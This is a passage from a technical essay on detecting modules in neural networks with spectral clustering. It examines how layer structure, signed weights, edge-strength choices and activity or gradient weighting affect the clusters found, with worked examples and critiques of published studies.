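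Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products would detect the cancellation, since 2·3 + 2·(−3) = 0. But this method fails on the earlier example. If an output adds h₁ and h₂ there, the paths from x₁ also sum to zero, 2·1 + (−2)·1 = 0, yet the output is 2|x₁ − x₂|, which depends on x₁. The two paths never cancel because h₁ and h₂ are never active at the same time. Whether opposite paths cancel depends on which units are active for which inputs, and the weights between pairs of neurons aren't enough to determine that.

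### Signed clusters in recurrent networks

The similarity reading is best supported in recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons feed back into one another at each time step. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks in which all of a neuron's outgoing recurrent weights have the same sign, following Dale's principle for neurons in the brain. Their design, EISep (excitatory–inhibitory separation), lets training change a neuron's sign.

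In one experiment, a network had to decide which of two noisy signals was stronger. Wang and colleagues grouped its neurons by their activity rather than their weights, according to whether they were more active when the first or the second signal was stronger. In the EISep network, the weights within each group were mainly positive and those between the groups mainly negative. An ordinary recurrent network showed no clear difference.

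For networks trained on 20 tasks, Wang and colleagues used two forms of signed spectral clustering. The first splits the weights into positive and negative parts, evens out differences in the neurons' incoming and outgoing totals, makes both parts symmetric, and applies a signed Laplacian to their difference. The second, known as the Gremban expansion, gives every neuron a plus copy and a minus copy. Positive weights join copies of the same kind and negative weights join copies of opposite kinds, so the enlarged graph has no negative edges and ordinary spectral clustering applies. Each neuron then takes the cluster of its plus copy. *Gremban Expansion for Signed Networks* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which the expansion did better than both the signed and the ordinary Laplacian, but that comparison did not include methods that ignore signs. In a tanh network, flipping a unit swaps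 its two copies and leaves the enlarged graph otherwise unchanged, but the flip can still change the unit's assigned cluster because only the plus copy's cluster is kept.

They scored the clusters by signed modularity. This takes the share of positive weight inside clusters, minus the share expected from the neurons' incoming and outgoing totals alone, and then subtracts the same quantity for negative weights. They tried 2 to 10 clusters, ran k-means five times for each number, and kept the division with the highest score. With both clustering methods, EISep networks scored higher than ordinary recurrent networks and earlier designs based on Dale's principle.

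Some of that gap may come from sparsity. EISep networks had many more near-zero weights, and a search over divisions can find higher modularity in a sparse network even when its weights are arranged at random. The protocol compares designs only with one another, so separating the effect of sparsity from that of how the weights are arranged would require shuffled copies of each network.

The two groups in the decision task also resemble h₁ and h₂. Wang and colleagues compare them to a winner-take-all circuit, in which each group excites itself and suppresses the other until one wins. The groups are two separate modules under the similarity reading, but they belong to one circuit under the dependence reading, because the network reaches its decision through the suppression between them.

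## Direction and layers: which clusters a layered graph allows

A recurrent network can have a weight between any two of its hidden neurons, but in a feed-forward network, weights connect only neighbouring layers and run one way. This layered pattern alone gives some clusters a lower normalised cut than others, whatever the network has learned. The calculations below use absolute weights except where signs are mentioned.

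### The block matrix

Number the layers from 0 (the inputs) to $m$ (the outputs), and let $W_j$ be the matrix of absolute weights from layer $j-1$ to layer $j$. If the rows and columns follow the order of the layers, a network with three weight matrices has the adjacency matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&W_1&0&0\\W_1^\top&0&W_2&0\\0&W_2^\top&0&W_3\\0&0&W_3^\top&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The blocks below the diagonal are the mirrored copies of the weights. *Clustering and Community Detection in Directed Networks* (2013), a survey, criticises this kind of conversion because it turns a one-way relation into a mutual one. A feed-forward network loses less information this way than most directed graphs do, because anyone who knows the order of the layers can recover the directions. But spectral clustering doesn't use that order, so reversing every connection to run from outputs to inputs would leave the graph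 and its clusters unchanged.

The diagonal blocks of the adjacency matrix are empty because no edge joins two neurons in the same layer. If a cluster lies within one layer, all its edges therefore lead to neurons outside the cluster, and it adds 1 to the n-cut, the most any cluster can add. This is true of a single neuron, half a layer or a whole layer, however similar the neurons are. A cluster can add less than 1 only if it includes neurons from at least two neighbouring layers.

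The weight graph is bipartite, with odd layers on one side and even layers on the other, although skip connections can break this pattern. The eigenvalues of a bipartite graph come in pairs around 1. If $f$ is an eigenvector with $Lf=\lambda Df$, or equivalently $Af=(1-\lambda)Df$, then reversing the sign of $f$ in every odd-numbered layer gives another eigenvector, with eigenvalue $2-\lambda$. In the running example, 0 pairs with 2 and 0.5 pairs with 1.5.

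The eigenvector for eigenvalue 2 is 1 in the even layers and −1 in the odd ones. Splitting the graph by sign cuts every edge and gives a normalised cut of 2, the worst possible score for two clusters. Some software looks for the eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix that are largest in absolute size. In that matrix, the eigenvalues 0 and 2 become 1 and −1, so the software would return this useless vector alongside the useful ones.

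Layer widths also fix part of the spectrum. The MLPs of Filan and colleagues have layers of 784, 256, 256, 256, 256 and 10 neurons. The two sets of alternate layers contain 1,296 and 522 neurons, so at least 774 of the 1,818 eigenvalues are exactly 1, and at most 522 are below 1.

### What a layer slice costs

A layer slice avoids the penalty for single-layer clusters by taking several whole layers. Let $S_j$ be the layer total of $W_j$, and split the network at that matrix, with all earlier layers in one slice and all later layers in the other. The split severs only the edges in $W_j$. An edge in an earlier matrix has both ends in the first slice, so it counts twice towards that slice's volume, while an edge in $W_j$ counts once. The same holds for the second slice, which gives

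$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{S_j}{2\sum_{i<j}S_i+S_j}+\frac{S_j}{2\sum_{i>j}S_i+S_j}.$$

Only the layer totals appear in this formula. The arrangement of the weights within each matrix makes no difference.

In the running example both layer totals are 8, so separating the inputs from the rest gives a normalised cut of 8/8 + 8/24, or about 1.33. Splitting the network into the two cross-layer modules gives a much lower value, 0.5. This comparison changes if the example has more layers, with the same weight matrix repeated. The value for the two modules stays at 0.5, because a quarter of the edge strength runs between them at every depth, but a cut between two layers severs a smaller share of the total edge strength with each added layer.

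Suppose two modules have equal volume and a fraction $p$ of all edge strength runs between them. Their n-cut is $2p$. If the graph has $m$ matrices with equal total edge strength and $m$ is odd, cutting the edges of the middle matrix gives two slices with an n-cut of $2/m$. The slices therefore have the lower n-cut whenever $p$ is greater than $1/m$. For the modules to have the lower n-cut, they must keep more than 80 per cent of the edge strength inside them with five matrices, and more than 96 per cent with 25.

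Spectral clustering favours slices even more than the n-cut does. For the extended running example, the scores and the eigenvalues of the matching eigenvectors are as follows.

| Weight matrices | Best two slices: n-cut | Two strands: n-cut | Slices: eigenvalue | Strands: eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
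| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With four matrices, the strands have the lower n-cut, but the algorithm returns slices because the eigenvector that orders neurons by depth has the lower eigenvalue. A slice boundary needs one large jump between two layers, whereas the relaxed problem lets the eigenvector's values change a little at each layer, and the squares of several small differences add up to less than the square of one large difference. The eigenvalue for slices is $1-\cos(\pi/m)$, which falls towards zero much faster than $2/m$.

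Keeping the direction of the edges doesn't remove the problem. The survey describes a conversion that starts from a random walk along the arrows. If $P$ holds the walk's step probabilities and the diagonal matrix $\Pi$ holds the long-run share of time at each node, the symmetric matrix $(\Pi P+P^\top\Pi)/2$ gives every group of nodes the same normalised cut as the directed walk. In a feed-forward network the walk stops at the outputs, so someone has to add a rule, such as sending the walker back to a random input. The walker then spends equal time in each layer. In a six-layer network, a walker in a three-layer slice leaves it on one step in three, so splitting the network into two such slices gives a normalised cut of 0.67 whatever the layer widths. Two modules with no structure give 1, so normalised cut still favours the slices.

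### Why two clusters showed no effect

Filan and colleagues tested several numbers of clusters on pruned MLPs. They trained the networks on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with or without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They trained ten networks in each of these four conditions and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. The ranges below cover the averages for the four conditions, and the last column is a calculation explained later.

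| Clusters | Trained networks | Shuffled copies | Networks below all 320 copies | Two slices, no other structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.312–0.333 | 0.312–0.330 | 0 of 40 | 0.337 |
| 4 | 1.73–2.00 | 1.99–2.04 | 37 of 40 | 2.337 |
| 7 | 4.08–4.56 | 4.61–4.71 | 40 of 40 | 5.337 |
| 10 | 6.46–7.14 | 7.26–7.42 | 39 of 40 | 8.337 |

Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold for any number of clusters that is not too small, but they don't explain why two is too small. The explanation below is an inference from the layer sizes and the published scores, not one of their findings.

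Suppose the mean absolute weight, counting zeros, is the same in all five matrices. The layer totals are then proportional to the number of entries, which gives 784, 256, 256, 256 and 10 in units of 256 entries. A split at the second matrix puts the inputs and the first hidden layer in one slice and everything else in the other. It costs

$$\frac{256}{2\cdot784+256}+\frac{256}{2\cdot522+256}\approx0.140+0.197=0.337.$$

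A split at the third matrix has a normalised cut of 0.43, and splits at the other three positions score above 1. The measured scores of 0.31 to 0.33 are very close to that of the lowest-scoring split. Spectral clustering would probably find that split. If all the weights had the same size, the second-lowest eigenvalue would be 0.20 and the next 0.89, and the eigenvector for 0.20 would be positive in the inputs and the first hidden layer and negative in all later layers.

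If the algorithm returns these slices, comparing the trained network with shuffled copies can't distinguish them, because shuffling leaves every layer total unchanged and the slices therefore have the same n-cut in both. The copies' scores are evidence that the algorithm does return slices. Two equal modules with an n-cut of 0.33 would have to keep five sixths of the edge strength inside them, which is not plausible for weights in random positions.

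Exact slices don't fit the scores perfectly, because they would give a trained network and all its copies identical scores. The copies' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.003, and in one condition their average was 0.009 below that of the trained networks. A few neurons probably ended up on the other side of the boundary. The assumption of equal mean weights is also a simplification. If only the first matrix differed, its mean absolute weight would have to be roughly 4 to 26 per cent larger than the others' to reproduce the measured range for the trained networks. A list of the neurons in each cluster would show whether the clusters are slices.

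The same reasoning explains why the effect returns with more clusters. Adding a third slice brings the total n-cut to at least 1.35, and the lowest value comes from separating the ten outputs. The alternative is to divide one of the two slices into modules. Dividing a slice without structure into $c$ modules that take equal shares of its layers adds exactly $c-1$ to the n-cut, so the total for three clusters is 1.34. Any real structure lowers it further. The arrangement of the weights, which shuffling destroys, therefore starts to matter from the third cluster onwards.

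For $k$ clusters, dividing two slices in this way gives a normalised cut of $k-2+0.337$, shown in the last column of the table. With two clusters, trained and shuffled networks both have almost exactly this value. With four or more, both have values well below it, because pruning leaves uneven weights that the algorithm can use to find lower cuts.

This calculation also changes the reference point for untrained networks, which was 11 for 12 clusters. Two slices divided into modules have an n-cut of only 10.34, within the measured range of 10.2 to 10.4. Most of the gap between untrained networks and 11 may therefore come from the layers, and little of it from chance patterns in the weights. The exact figure depends on the layer totals, and would be 10.39 if the weights in the first matrix were 30 per cent smaller on average. Rescaling neurons can also change the layer totals, and so move the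 boundary that gives the lowest n-cut.

### Graphs of one layer or one matrix

Clustering a smaller part of the network at a time can avoid slices. Hod and colleagues compare graphs of the whole network with layer-wise graphs, which each contain one layer and the layers next to it. For a hidden layer, this graph has three layers and two weight matrices. Splitting it into two slices always leaves one slice with a single layer, which contributes 1 to the normalised cut, and the other slice adds a positive amount. Two modules with no structure have a normalised cut of exactly 1, so two slices never have the lowest value. In a graph of a single weight matrix, two slices have a normalised cut of 2.

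The drawback of clustering each layer separately is that the clusters in neighbouring layers need not fit together. A whole-network graph can reveal a module that runs through five layers, while five layer-wise graphs give five groupings that someone would still have to match.

Hod and colleagues end up with single-layer groups whether they cluster the whole network or each layer separately. They divide each whole-network cluster by layer into "subclusters", because layers at different depths tend to represent different things. For the layer-wise graphs, they ask for as many clusters in each layer as the whole-network clustering produced there, to compare the two methods. They also leave out any subcluster that contains every neuron in its layer. A slice consists entirely of such subclusters, so their later tests would skip any slices the algorithm returned.

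### Co-clustering a single weight matrix

For a single matrix, a decomposition provides a shortcut for grouping senders and receivers together. *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (Dhillon, 2001) developed it for tables in which each entry links a word to a document that contains it. *Bipartite graph partitioning and data clustering*, from around the same time, uses the same decomposition for a normalised cut of bipartite graphs.

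Let $B$ be a matrix of non-negative edge strengths, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ hold its row sums and column sums on their diagonals. The method works on the scaled matrix

$$\hat B=D_1^{-1/2}\,B\,D_2^{-1/2}.$$

A singular value decomposition writes $\hat B$ as a sum of patterns. Each pattern has a left vector with one number per sender, a right vector with one number per receiver, and a strength $\sigma$ called the singular value. Each $\sigma$ corresponds to the eigenvalues $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$ of the bipartite graph's normalised Laplacian, so the largest singular values correspond to the lowest eigenvalues. The largest singular value is always 1, and its vectors don't separate anything. Dhillon therefore uses the second left and right vectors to divide the graph in two.

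For the first weight matrix of the running example, the scaled matrix has 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it, and its singular values are 1 and 0.5. The second pair of singular vectors groups x₁ with h₁ and x₂ with h₂. This division has an n-cut of 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5, which equals 1 minus the second singular value.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, apply this kind of co-clustering to trained networks. They scale the matrix, compute the first $k$ singular vectors, and run k-means once on the senders and once on the receivers. Then they measure clusterability, the share of squared weight that lies inside the modules:

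$$C=\frac{\text{sum of }W_{ij}^2\text{ over pairs in the same module}}{\text{sum of }W_{ij}^2\text{ over all pairs}}.$$

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they found a clusterability of 0.6 with two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. They conclude that the modules are highly enmeshed. That may well be true, but the algorithm in their appendix doesn't specify several details that affect the clusterability they measured.

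Clusters of senders have to be matched with clusters of receivers, because k-means runs separately on each side and the first cluster of senders has no connection to the first cluster of receivers. In the running example, the correct matching gives a clusterability of 18/20 = 0.9, and the wrong one gives 0.1. The average over all matchings is always 1/*k*, so the best matching can never score below 1/*k*. The appendix describes no matching step. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, it lists scores of 0.240 with four clusters, 0.161 with six and 0.120 with eight, all slightly below 1/*k*. These scores cannot come from the best matching, so the clusters may be better than they appear.

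Unequal cluster sizes can instead raise the score, because clusterability doesn't divide by volume. Putting every neuron in one module would give a perfect 1. With two clusters, dividing both senders and receivers 72 to 28 would give about 0.6, even if all weights were the same size. The chance level of 0.5 applies to equal clusters, and k-means doesn't produce clusters of equal size.

The treatment of signs is also unclear. The appendix uses the weight matrix itself as the table of similarities and mentions no absolute value or squaring before the decomposition. Squaring removes the signs only later, when clusterability is computed. If a row of signed weights has a negative sum, $D_1^{-1/2}$ contains the square root of a negative number. The code must handle such rows, but the published steps don't include a method for this.

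*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier version of the work, doesn't square the weights in the measure either. With signed weights, that formula isn't really a share, because it can exceed 1. A 2×2 matrix with 3 on the diagonal and −1 off it would score 6/4 = 1.5. Both versions report 0.6 for two clusters on CIFAR-10 despite the different formulas, which suggests that at least one formula doesn't match the code.

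The problems of matching and size do not affect the networks that Golechha and colleagues train to be modular. There they fix the modules in advance as equal blocks of consecutive neurons and add a term to the training objective that rewards clusterability. After two rounds of such training, Pythia-70m scored between 0.946 and 0.983, depending on the number of clusters. Modules in single matrices don't automatically form deeper ones, though. As Golechha and colleagues point out, the receiving clusters of one matrix would have to be the sending clusters of the next. (Whether such modules do distinct jobs is a separate question.)

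### Neurons that share inputs or outputs

All the graphs so far link a neuron to the neurons it exchanges signals with. A different approach links neurons in the same layer if they have similar connections. The 2013 survey calls clusters of the first kind density-based and clusters of the second kind pattern-based. Its example of a pattern-based cluster is two competing companies whose websites link to the same pages and receive links from the same pages, but never link to each other. Neurons in the same layer also never link to each other.

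Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, argue that ordinary community detection doesn't suit layered networks. Most such methods assume that members of a community have more links with one another than with outsiders, but neurons in the same layer aren't linked to one another. Their method keeps a link wherever the absolute weight exceeds a threshold. It then finds groups within each layer whose members have similar probabilities of links from each neuron in the layer before and to each neuron in the layer after. It does this by fitting these probabilities to the network and assigning each neuron to its most likely group. Finally, it draws a single bundled connection between two groups in neighbouring layers if, for example, a large enough fraction of the possible links between them exist.

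Matrix products give a more direct way to measure shared connections. For a hidden layer with incoming weights $W_1$ and outgoing weights $W_2$,

$$(W_1^\top W_1)_{ij}=\sum_k (W_1)_{ki}(W_1)_{kj},\qquad (W_2W_2^\top)_{ij}=\sum_k (W_2)_{ik}(W_2)_{jk}.$$

The first product is large if neurons $i$ and $j$ have strong weights from the same inputs, and the second is large if they have strong weights to the same outputs. According to the survey, Satuluri and Parthasarathy proposed this kind of conversion for directed graphs in general, where nodes with similar incoming and outgoing edges can form a meaningful cluster.

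Their preferred version also reduces the influence of nodes with very many links. *Lead-lag detection and network clustering for multivariate time series* (2022) gives the formula as

$$\tilde A=D_o^{-1/2}AD_i^{-1/2}A^\top D_o^{-1/2}+D_i^{-1/2}A^\top D_o^{-1/2}AD_i^{-1/2},$$

where $A$ holds only the directed edges, and $D_o$ and $D_i$ hold each node's outgoing and incoming totals. The first term covers shared receivers and the second shared senders.

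In a layered network, two neurons can share a sender or a receiver only if they are in the same layer. The new graph therefore has edges only within layers, whereas the weight graph has edges only between them. Treating each layer as a cluster now gives a normalised cut of 0, the best possible score, but this only recovers the layers we already knew. The method is therefore useful only for one layer at a time, and it cannot find modules that span layers unless someone links the groups afterwards, as Watanabe and colleagues do.

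The two approaches are closer than this contrast suggests, because the left singular vectors of $\hat B$ are also the eigenvectors of $\hat B\hat B^\top$, which measures shared receivers after scaling. Co-clustering a single matrix by its direct links therefore also groups senders that share receivers. *Spectral clustering algorithms for the detection of clusters* (2018), a paper on directed graphs with block structure, notes the same similarity between singular vectors and shared-link clustering. Watanabe and colleagues' objection is too strong for normalised cut, which can put two neurons from the same layer in one cluster because they share neighbours.

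With two matrices, however, the approaches can give different results. One example is a network with eight inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. Inputs x₁ to x₄ each connect to both h₁ and h₂ with weight 1, and x₅ to x₈ each connect to both h₃ and h₄ with weight 1. Hidden neurons h₁ and h₃ each connect to output y₁ with weight 3, and h₂ and h₄ each connect to y₂ with weight 3. All other weights are 0.

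The best two-way division of the weight graph keeps h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄. Each cluster also contains the four inputs its pair shares and one output. This division cuts two edges of strength 3, and each cluster has a volume of 28, so the n-cut is 6/28 + 6/28, or about 0.43. Grouping h₁ with h₃ and h₂ with h₄ instead cuts one edge at every input, for a total strength of 8, and gives an n-cut of 0.57.

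Grouping by shared connections gives the opposite result. The four shared inputs link h₁ and h₂ with a strength of 4·(1·1) = 4, while the one shared output links h₁ and h₃ with a strength of 3·3 = 9. Adding the two products therefore groups h₁ with h₃. The degree-discounted version narrows the gap to 0.71 against 1.22 but doesn't reverse it. The results differ because direct links only add weights, which lets four weak links outweigh one strong link, while the products multiply weights before adding them, which favours the strong link.

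A graph that uses only shared inputs would pair h₁ with h₂, which receive the same signals and always have the same value but affect different outputs. A graph that uses only shared outputs would pair h₁ with h₃, which respond to different inputs but have the same effect. Neither grouping is wrong. The weight graph and the sum of the two products both choose between them by the size of the weights, which has nothing to do with what an engineer might want to know.

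Trained networks show the same conflict. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared the two kinds of similarity in 249 MLPs trained on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Two neurons are similar by its upstream measures if they respond similarly to inputs, and by its downstream measures if they have similar effects on the output or the training loss.

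Two of these measures extend the matrix products to the whole network. A Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each value in one layer changes when a value in another layer changes slightly. For the upstream measure, $J$ describes how hidden neurons respond to inputs, and the similarity is $JJ^\top$. For the downstream measure, $J$ describes how outputs respond to hidden neurons, and the similarity is $J^\top J$. Lange and colleagues average both similarities over test images and then take absolute values.

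If all units were linear, these tables would depend only on the weights. With ReLU units, they also depend on which neurons are active. For example, the earlier hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + 2x₂) have incoming weights whose dot product is −8, and taking the absolute value turns this into a strong link. But the two neurons are never active for the same input, so their upstream similarity computed from the Jacobian is 0.

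Lange and colleagues found that clusters from different upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did clusters from different downstream measures, but upstream and downstream clusters showed little agreement. They had expected all their measures to give broadly consistent results. They clustered each layer separately by maximising ordinary, unsigned modularity, so the comparison involves neither slices nor n-cut. The networks were small and all learned one task. The disagreement was slightly stronger in 500 untrained networks, so training didn't cause it.

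## How strong an edge should be: absolute value, square, kernel norm or activity

Grouping neurons by shared connections favours one strong link over several weak ones because it multiplies weights before adding them. Squaring the weights has the same effect in an ordinary weight graph. The absolute value and the square are both cases of $A_{ij}=|w_{ij}|^p$, where a higher $p$ gives large weights more influence relative to small ones.

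In the running example, the two modules have an n-cut of $2/(3^p+1)$, which for the same network is 0.5 with absolute values, 0.2 with squares and 0.07 with cubes. With $p=0$, every non-zero weight counts as 1, and the n-cut rises to 1, the reference value for a network with no structure. A lower n-cut after squaring is therefore not evidence that the modules are better separated. Comparing the network with its shuffled copies avoids this mistake, because the same six of the 36 copies match the modules' score whether the strengths are absolute values or squares.

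### When the power changes the clusters

The power can also change the clusters. Suppose a neuron receives one hundred weights of 0.1 from one group of neurons and a single weight of 3 from another. Under absolute values, the first group's weights total 10 and the second's total 3. Under squares, the totals are 1 and 9. If the two groups otherwise have equal volume, the n-cut is lower when the neuron joins the group with the larger total, so squaring moves it from the first group to the second. The neuron switches groups at a power of about 1.35.

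Absolute values suit senders that move together. If all hundred senders rise by one, they change the receiver's total by 10, while the same rise in the single strong sender changes it by 3. Squares suit senders that vary independently and by similar amounts, because each then contributes to the variance of the total in proportion to its squared weight. The hundred together contribute 1 unit and the strong sender 9. You can't tell from the weights into the neuron which case applies.

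Golechha and colleagues cluster with unsquared weights but score the clusters with squared ones, so large weights between modules lower the score disproportionately. Clustering could put a neuron like the one above in the first group, where it could lower the score because nine tenths of its squared weight comes from outside that group.

### How the spread of strengths affects detection

Recent theory gives one reason to be wary of high powers. In *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025) studied random graphs with two hidden communities of equal size. They asked how much links within a community must differ from links between communities before a spectral method can do better than guessing.

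In one version of their model, the communities affect only which edges exist, and the strengths come from the same distribution everywhere. Let $K$ be the average number of edges per node. The average number of edges inside a node's community must then exceed the average number leaving it by at least

$$\Delta^*=\sqrt{K\,\frac{\langle w^2\rangle}{\langle w\rangle^2}},$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over edge strengths. The fraction is 1 if all strengths are equal, which makes detection easiest. Exponentially distributed strengths give a fraction of 2 and raise the threshold by a factor of √2. For weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the formula gives a factor of 1.25 for absolute values and 1.73 for squares. Squaring hurts here because it amplifies differences in strength that have nothing to do with the communities.

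This version resembles a heavily pruned network, where the pattern of surviving edges might show the modules. In an unpruned MLP nearly every possible edge exists, so making all strengths equal would erase any modules. Radicchi and colleagues' other version fits an unpruned MLP better, because its edges are placed at random and only their strengths depend on whether they join nodes in the same community.

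Squaring can help in that case. By the paper's formula, for a hidden neuron with 512 edges, absolute values reveal the modules only if weights inside modules have a standard deviation about 12 per cent larger than weights between them. Squares need a difference of only 8 per cent, because squaring roughly doubles the relative gap, although it also adds noise. The advantage is probably smaller in a real MLP, where the number of edges per neuron is fixed rather than random.

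The formulas are for modularity rather than n-cut, and the model has no layers, so these percentages are not thresholds for actual neural networks. Radicchi and colleagues suggest that taking logarithms or ranks of the strengths could make communities easier to detect, but they did not test this. A plain logarithm would not suit a weight graph because it makes every strength below 1 negative.

### Convolutional layers: one number for a grid of weights

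A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across an image, applying the same weights at every position. Each output channel is a map of one detector's response at those positions. Making every position a separate node would repeat each weight hundreds or thousands of times, so Filan and colleagues use one node per channel. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

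A two-dimensional slice of the kernel, often 3 by 3, connects each input channel to each output channel. Filan and colleagues use the slice's L₁ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, as the edge strength. They also tried the L₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and found similar results.

The L₁ and L₂ norms can rank edges differently. A slice with nine weights of 1 has an L₁ norm of 9 and an L₂ norm of 3, while a slice whose only nonzero weight is 5 has a norm of 5 under both. The disagreement is limited because the L₁ norm of a 3 by 3 slice is always between one and three times its L₂ norm.

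Their check doesn't settle the choice between absolute values and squares. The L₂ norm takes a square root after adding the squares, so for a slice with a single weight, both norms equal that weight's absolute value. Squaring the L₂ norm would be equivalent to squaring the weights in an MLP.

Both norms also discard the pattern inside the slice. A slice with a column of 1s, a column of 0s and a column of −1s detects vertical edges in its input. Its L₁ norm is 6, yet it contributes nothing wherever the input is uniform.

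Summing over a whole kernel slice may also make edge strengths more even. Untrained small convolutional networks had n-cuts between 10.90 and 10.95 for 12 clusters, closer to the landmark of 11 than the 10.2 to 10.4 of untrained MLPs. But their graphs also have only three layers, so dividing them by layer doesn't give a low n-cut, which could also explain the higher values. The published results don't separate the two explanations.

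### Patterns as nodes

Meller and Berkouk (2023), in *Singular Value Representation*, change the nodes as well as the edges. They argue that a graph of individual neurons does not show patterns of activity that many neurons share. Each of their nodes, called a spectral neuron, is a pair of singular vectors of a layer's weight matrix. One vector is an input pattern and the other is the output pattern it produces.

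Two spectral neurons in consecutive layers share a strong edge if the output pattern of the first resembles the input pattern of the second. If $u_k$ is the output pattern of spectral neuron $k$ and $v_l$ is the input pattern of spectral neuron $l$ in the next layer, both scaled to length 1, the edge strength is $(v_l^\top u_k)^2$, which lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying a weight matrix by a positive number doesn't change the edge strength, because it does not depend on the singular values.

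In the running example, both layers have the same two patterns, the sum of the two strands and their difference. The sum patterns overlap perfectly, as do the difference patterns, but sum patterns don't overlap with difference patterns at all. The graph therefore splits into two clusters with an n-cut of 0, but neither cluster corresponds to a strand, because both patterns involve every neuron.

This division is correct for non-negative inputs. All hidden units are then active, so the sum of the outputs depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the difference between the outputs depends only on the difference between the inputs. The division fails for negative inputs because the graph leaves out ReLU. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the inputs sum to 0, but h₂ is inactive and the outputs are 6 and 2. The difference between the inputs has made the outputs sum to 8, through a path that has no edge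 in the graph.

A drawback of ignoring singular values is that a pattern the layer amplifies a hundredfold counts the same as one it almost erases. Meller and Berkouk compare the overlaps with those of random patterns, whose expected value is $1/n$ for a layer of $n$ neurons. In a small network trained on MNIST, the strongest overlaps joined patterns with high singular values, and the rest looked random. Removing the random-looking part changed test accuracy by at most about one percentage point. For convolutional layers, Meller and Berkouk flatten the weights into a matrix before the decomposition and define edge strength as the sum of squared entries of the small filter that links two patterns.

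### Silent neurons

All these strengths come from the weights alone. *Neural Persistence* (2018), which measures the complexity of networks from their weight graphs, gives the usual justification that larger absolute weights indicate more influence on the next layer. But if a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every input in the data, a weight of 3 from it to another neuron contributes nothing, and the absolute-weight graph still has a strong edge between them.

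One remedy multiplies the weight by the sender's activity. If $a_i(x)$ is the value of neuron $i$ on input $x$, the edge strength is

$$A_{ij}(x)=|a_i(x)\,w_{ij}|.$$

*Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses such edges because activations near zero matter little to the network's decision. *Topological Uncertainty* (2021) points out that these edges give one graph per input instead of one per network. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same edges to recognise inputs unlike the training data, where having one graph per input is an advantage.

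A single partition of the network needs a single graph, so the strengths must be averaged over a dataset. The average is $|w_{ij}|$ times the sender's mean absolute activity, so the only change from the absolute-weight graph is one extra factor per sending neuron.

That factor removes silent senders but leaves two other problems. A neuron whose value is always 10 gets strong outgoing edges, even though it acts as a constant bias and carries no information about the input. A silent neuron also keeps strong incoming edges from active senders.

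Adding a gradient removes the edges into silent receivers. Let $z_j$ be the receiver's total before ReLU and $y$ the output of interest. The strength becomes

$$A_{ij}(x)=\left|a_i(x)\,w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\right|,$$

where the last factor measures how much $y$ changes when $z_j$ changes slightly. The product estimates how much $y$ would change without this one contribution. An inactive receiver has a gradient of zero, and so does an active one that has no effect on the output. (The product also stays the same when someone rescales a hidden ReLU neuron.)

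Researchers now use related measures to trace computations in large networks. *ADAG* (2026) treats the edge between two neurons in a language model as the part of the target's activation that came from the source on a particular input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides each edge's strength by the target neuron's total attribution, and can block gradients through the neurons in between to isolate the direct effect. For diffusion models, *DifFRACT* (2026) calculates an edge by multiplying an activation by a "virtual weight" that contains the gradient.

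The earlier pair of hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + 2x₂), shows what gradients add and how much they depend on the data. Suppose y = h₁ + h₂ and the dataset has two inputs, (5, 3) and (3, 5). On (5, 3) only h₁ is active, and its edges to x₁ and x₂ have strengths 10 and 6. On (3, 5) only h₂ is active, and its edges have strengths 6 and 10.

| Average edge strength | x₁–h₁ | x₂–h₁ | x₁–h₂ | x₂–h₂ | Best pairing |
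|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute weight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| activity × weight | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | tie |
| with gradient, inputs (5, 3) and (3, 5) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | x₁ with h₁ |
| with gradient, inputs (−3, −5) and (−5, −3) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | x₁ with h₂ |

The last row subtracts 8 from every input value. The hidden units depend only on the difference between the inputs, so their values don't change, and neither does the output. The clusters still flip, because activity is measured from zero and the shift moves the inputs to the other side of zero.

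Gradients don't solve the problem of cancelling paths either. In the earlier network, h₁ and h₂ are identical and enter the output with weights 3 and −3. The two contributions from x still look large because the absolute value applies to each edge before they can cancel.

The best evidence that gradients help comes from a study of a language model, although its method doesn't weight edges this way. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on each text prompt and kept the five highest-scoring in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than expected by chance, and searched the resulting graph for communities.

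They compared scores by counting the prompts that the communities could explain. A community explains a prompt if, in some set of layers, removing the community substantially changes the model's prediction and keeping almost nothing but the community preserves it.

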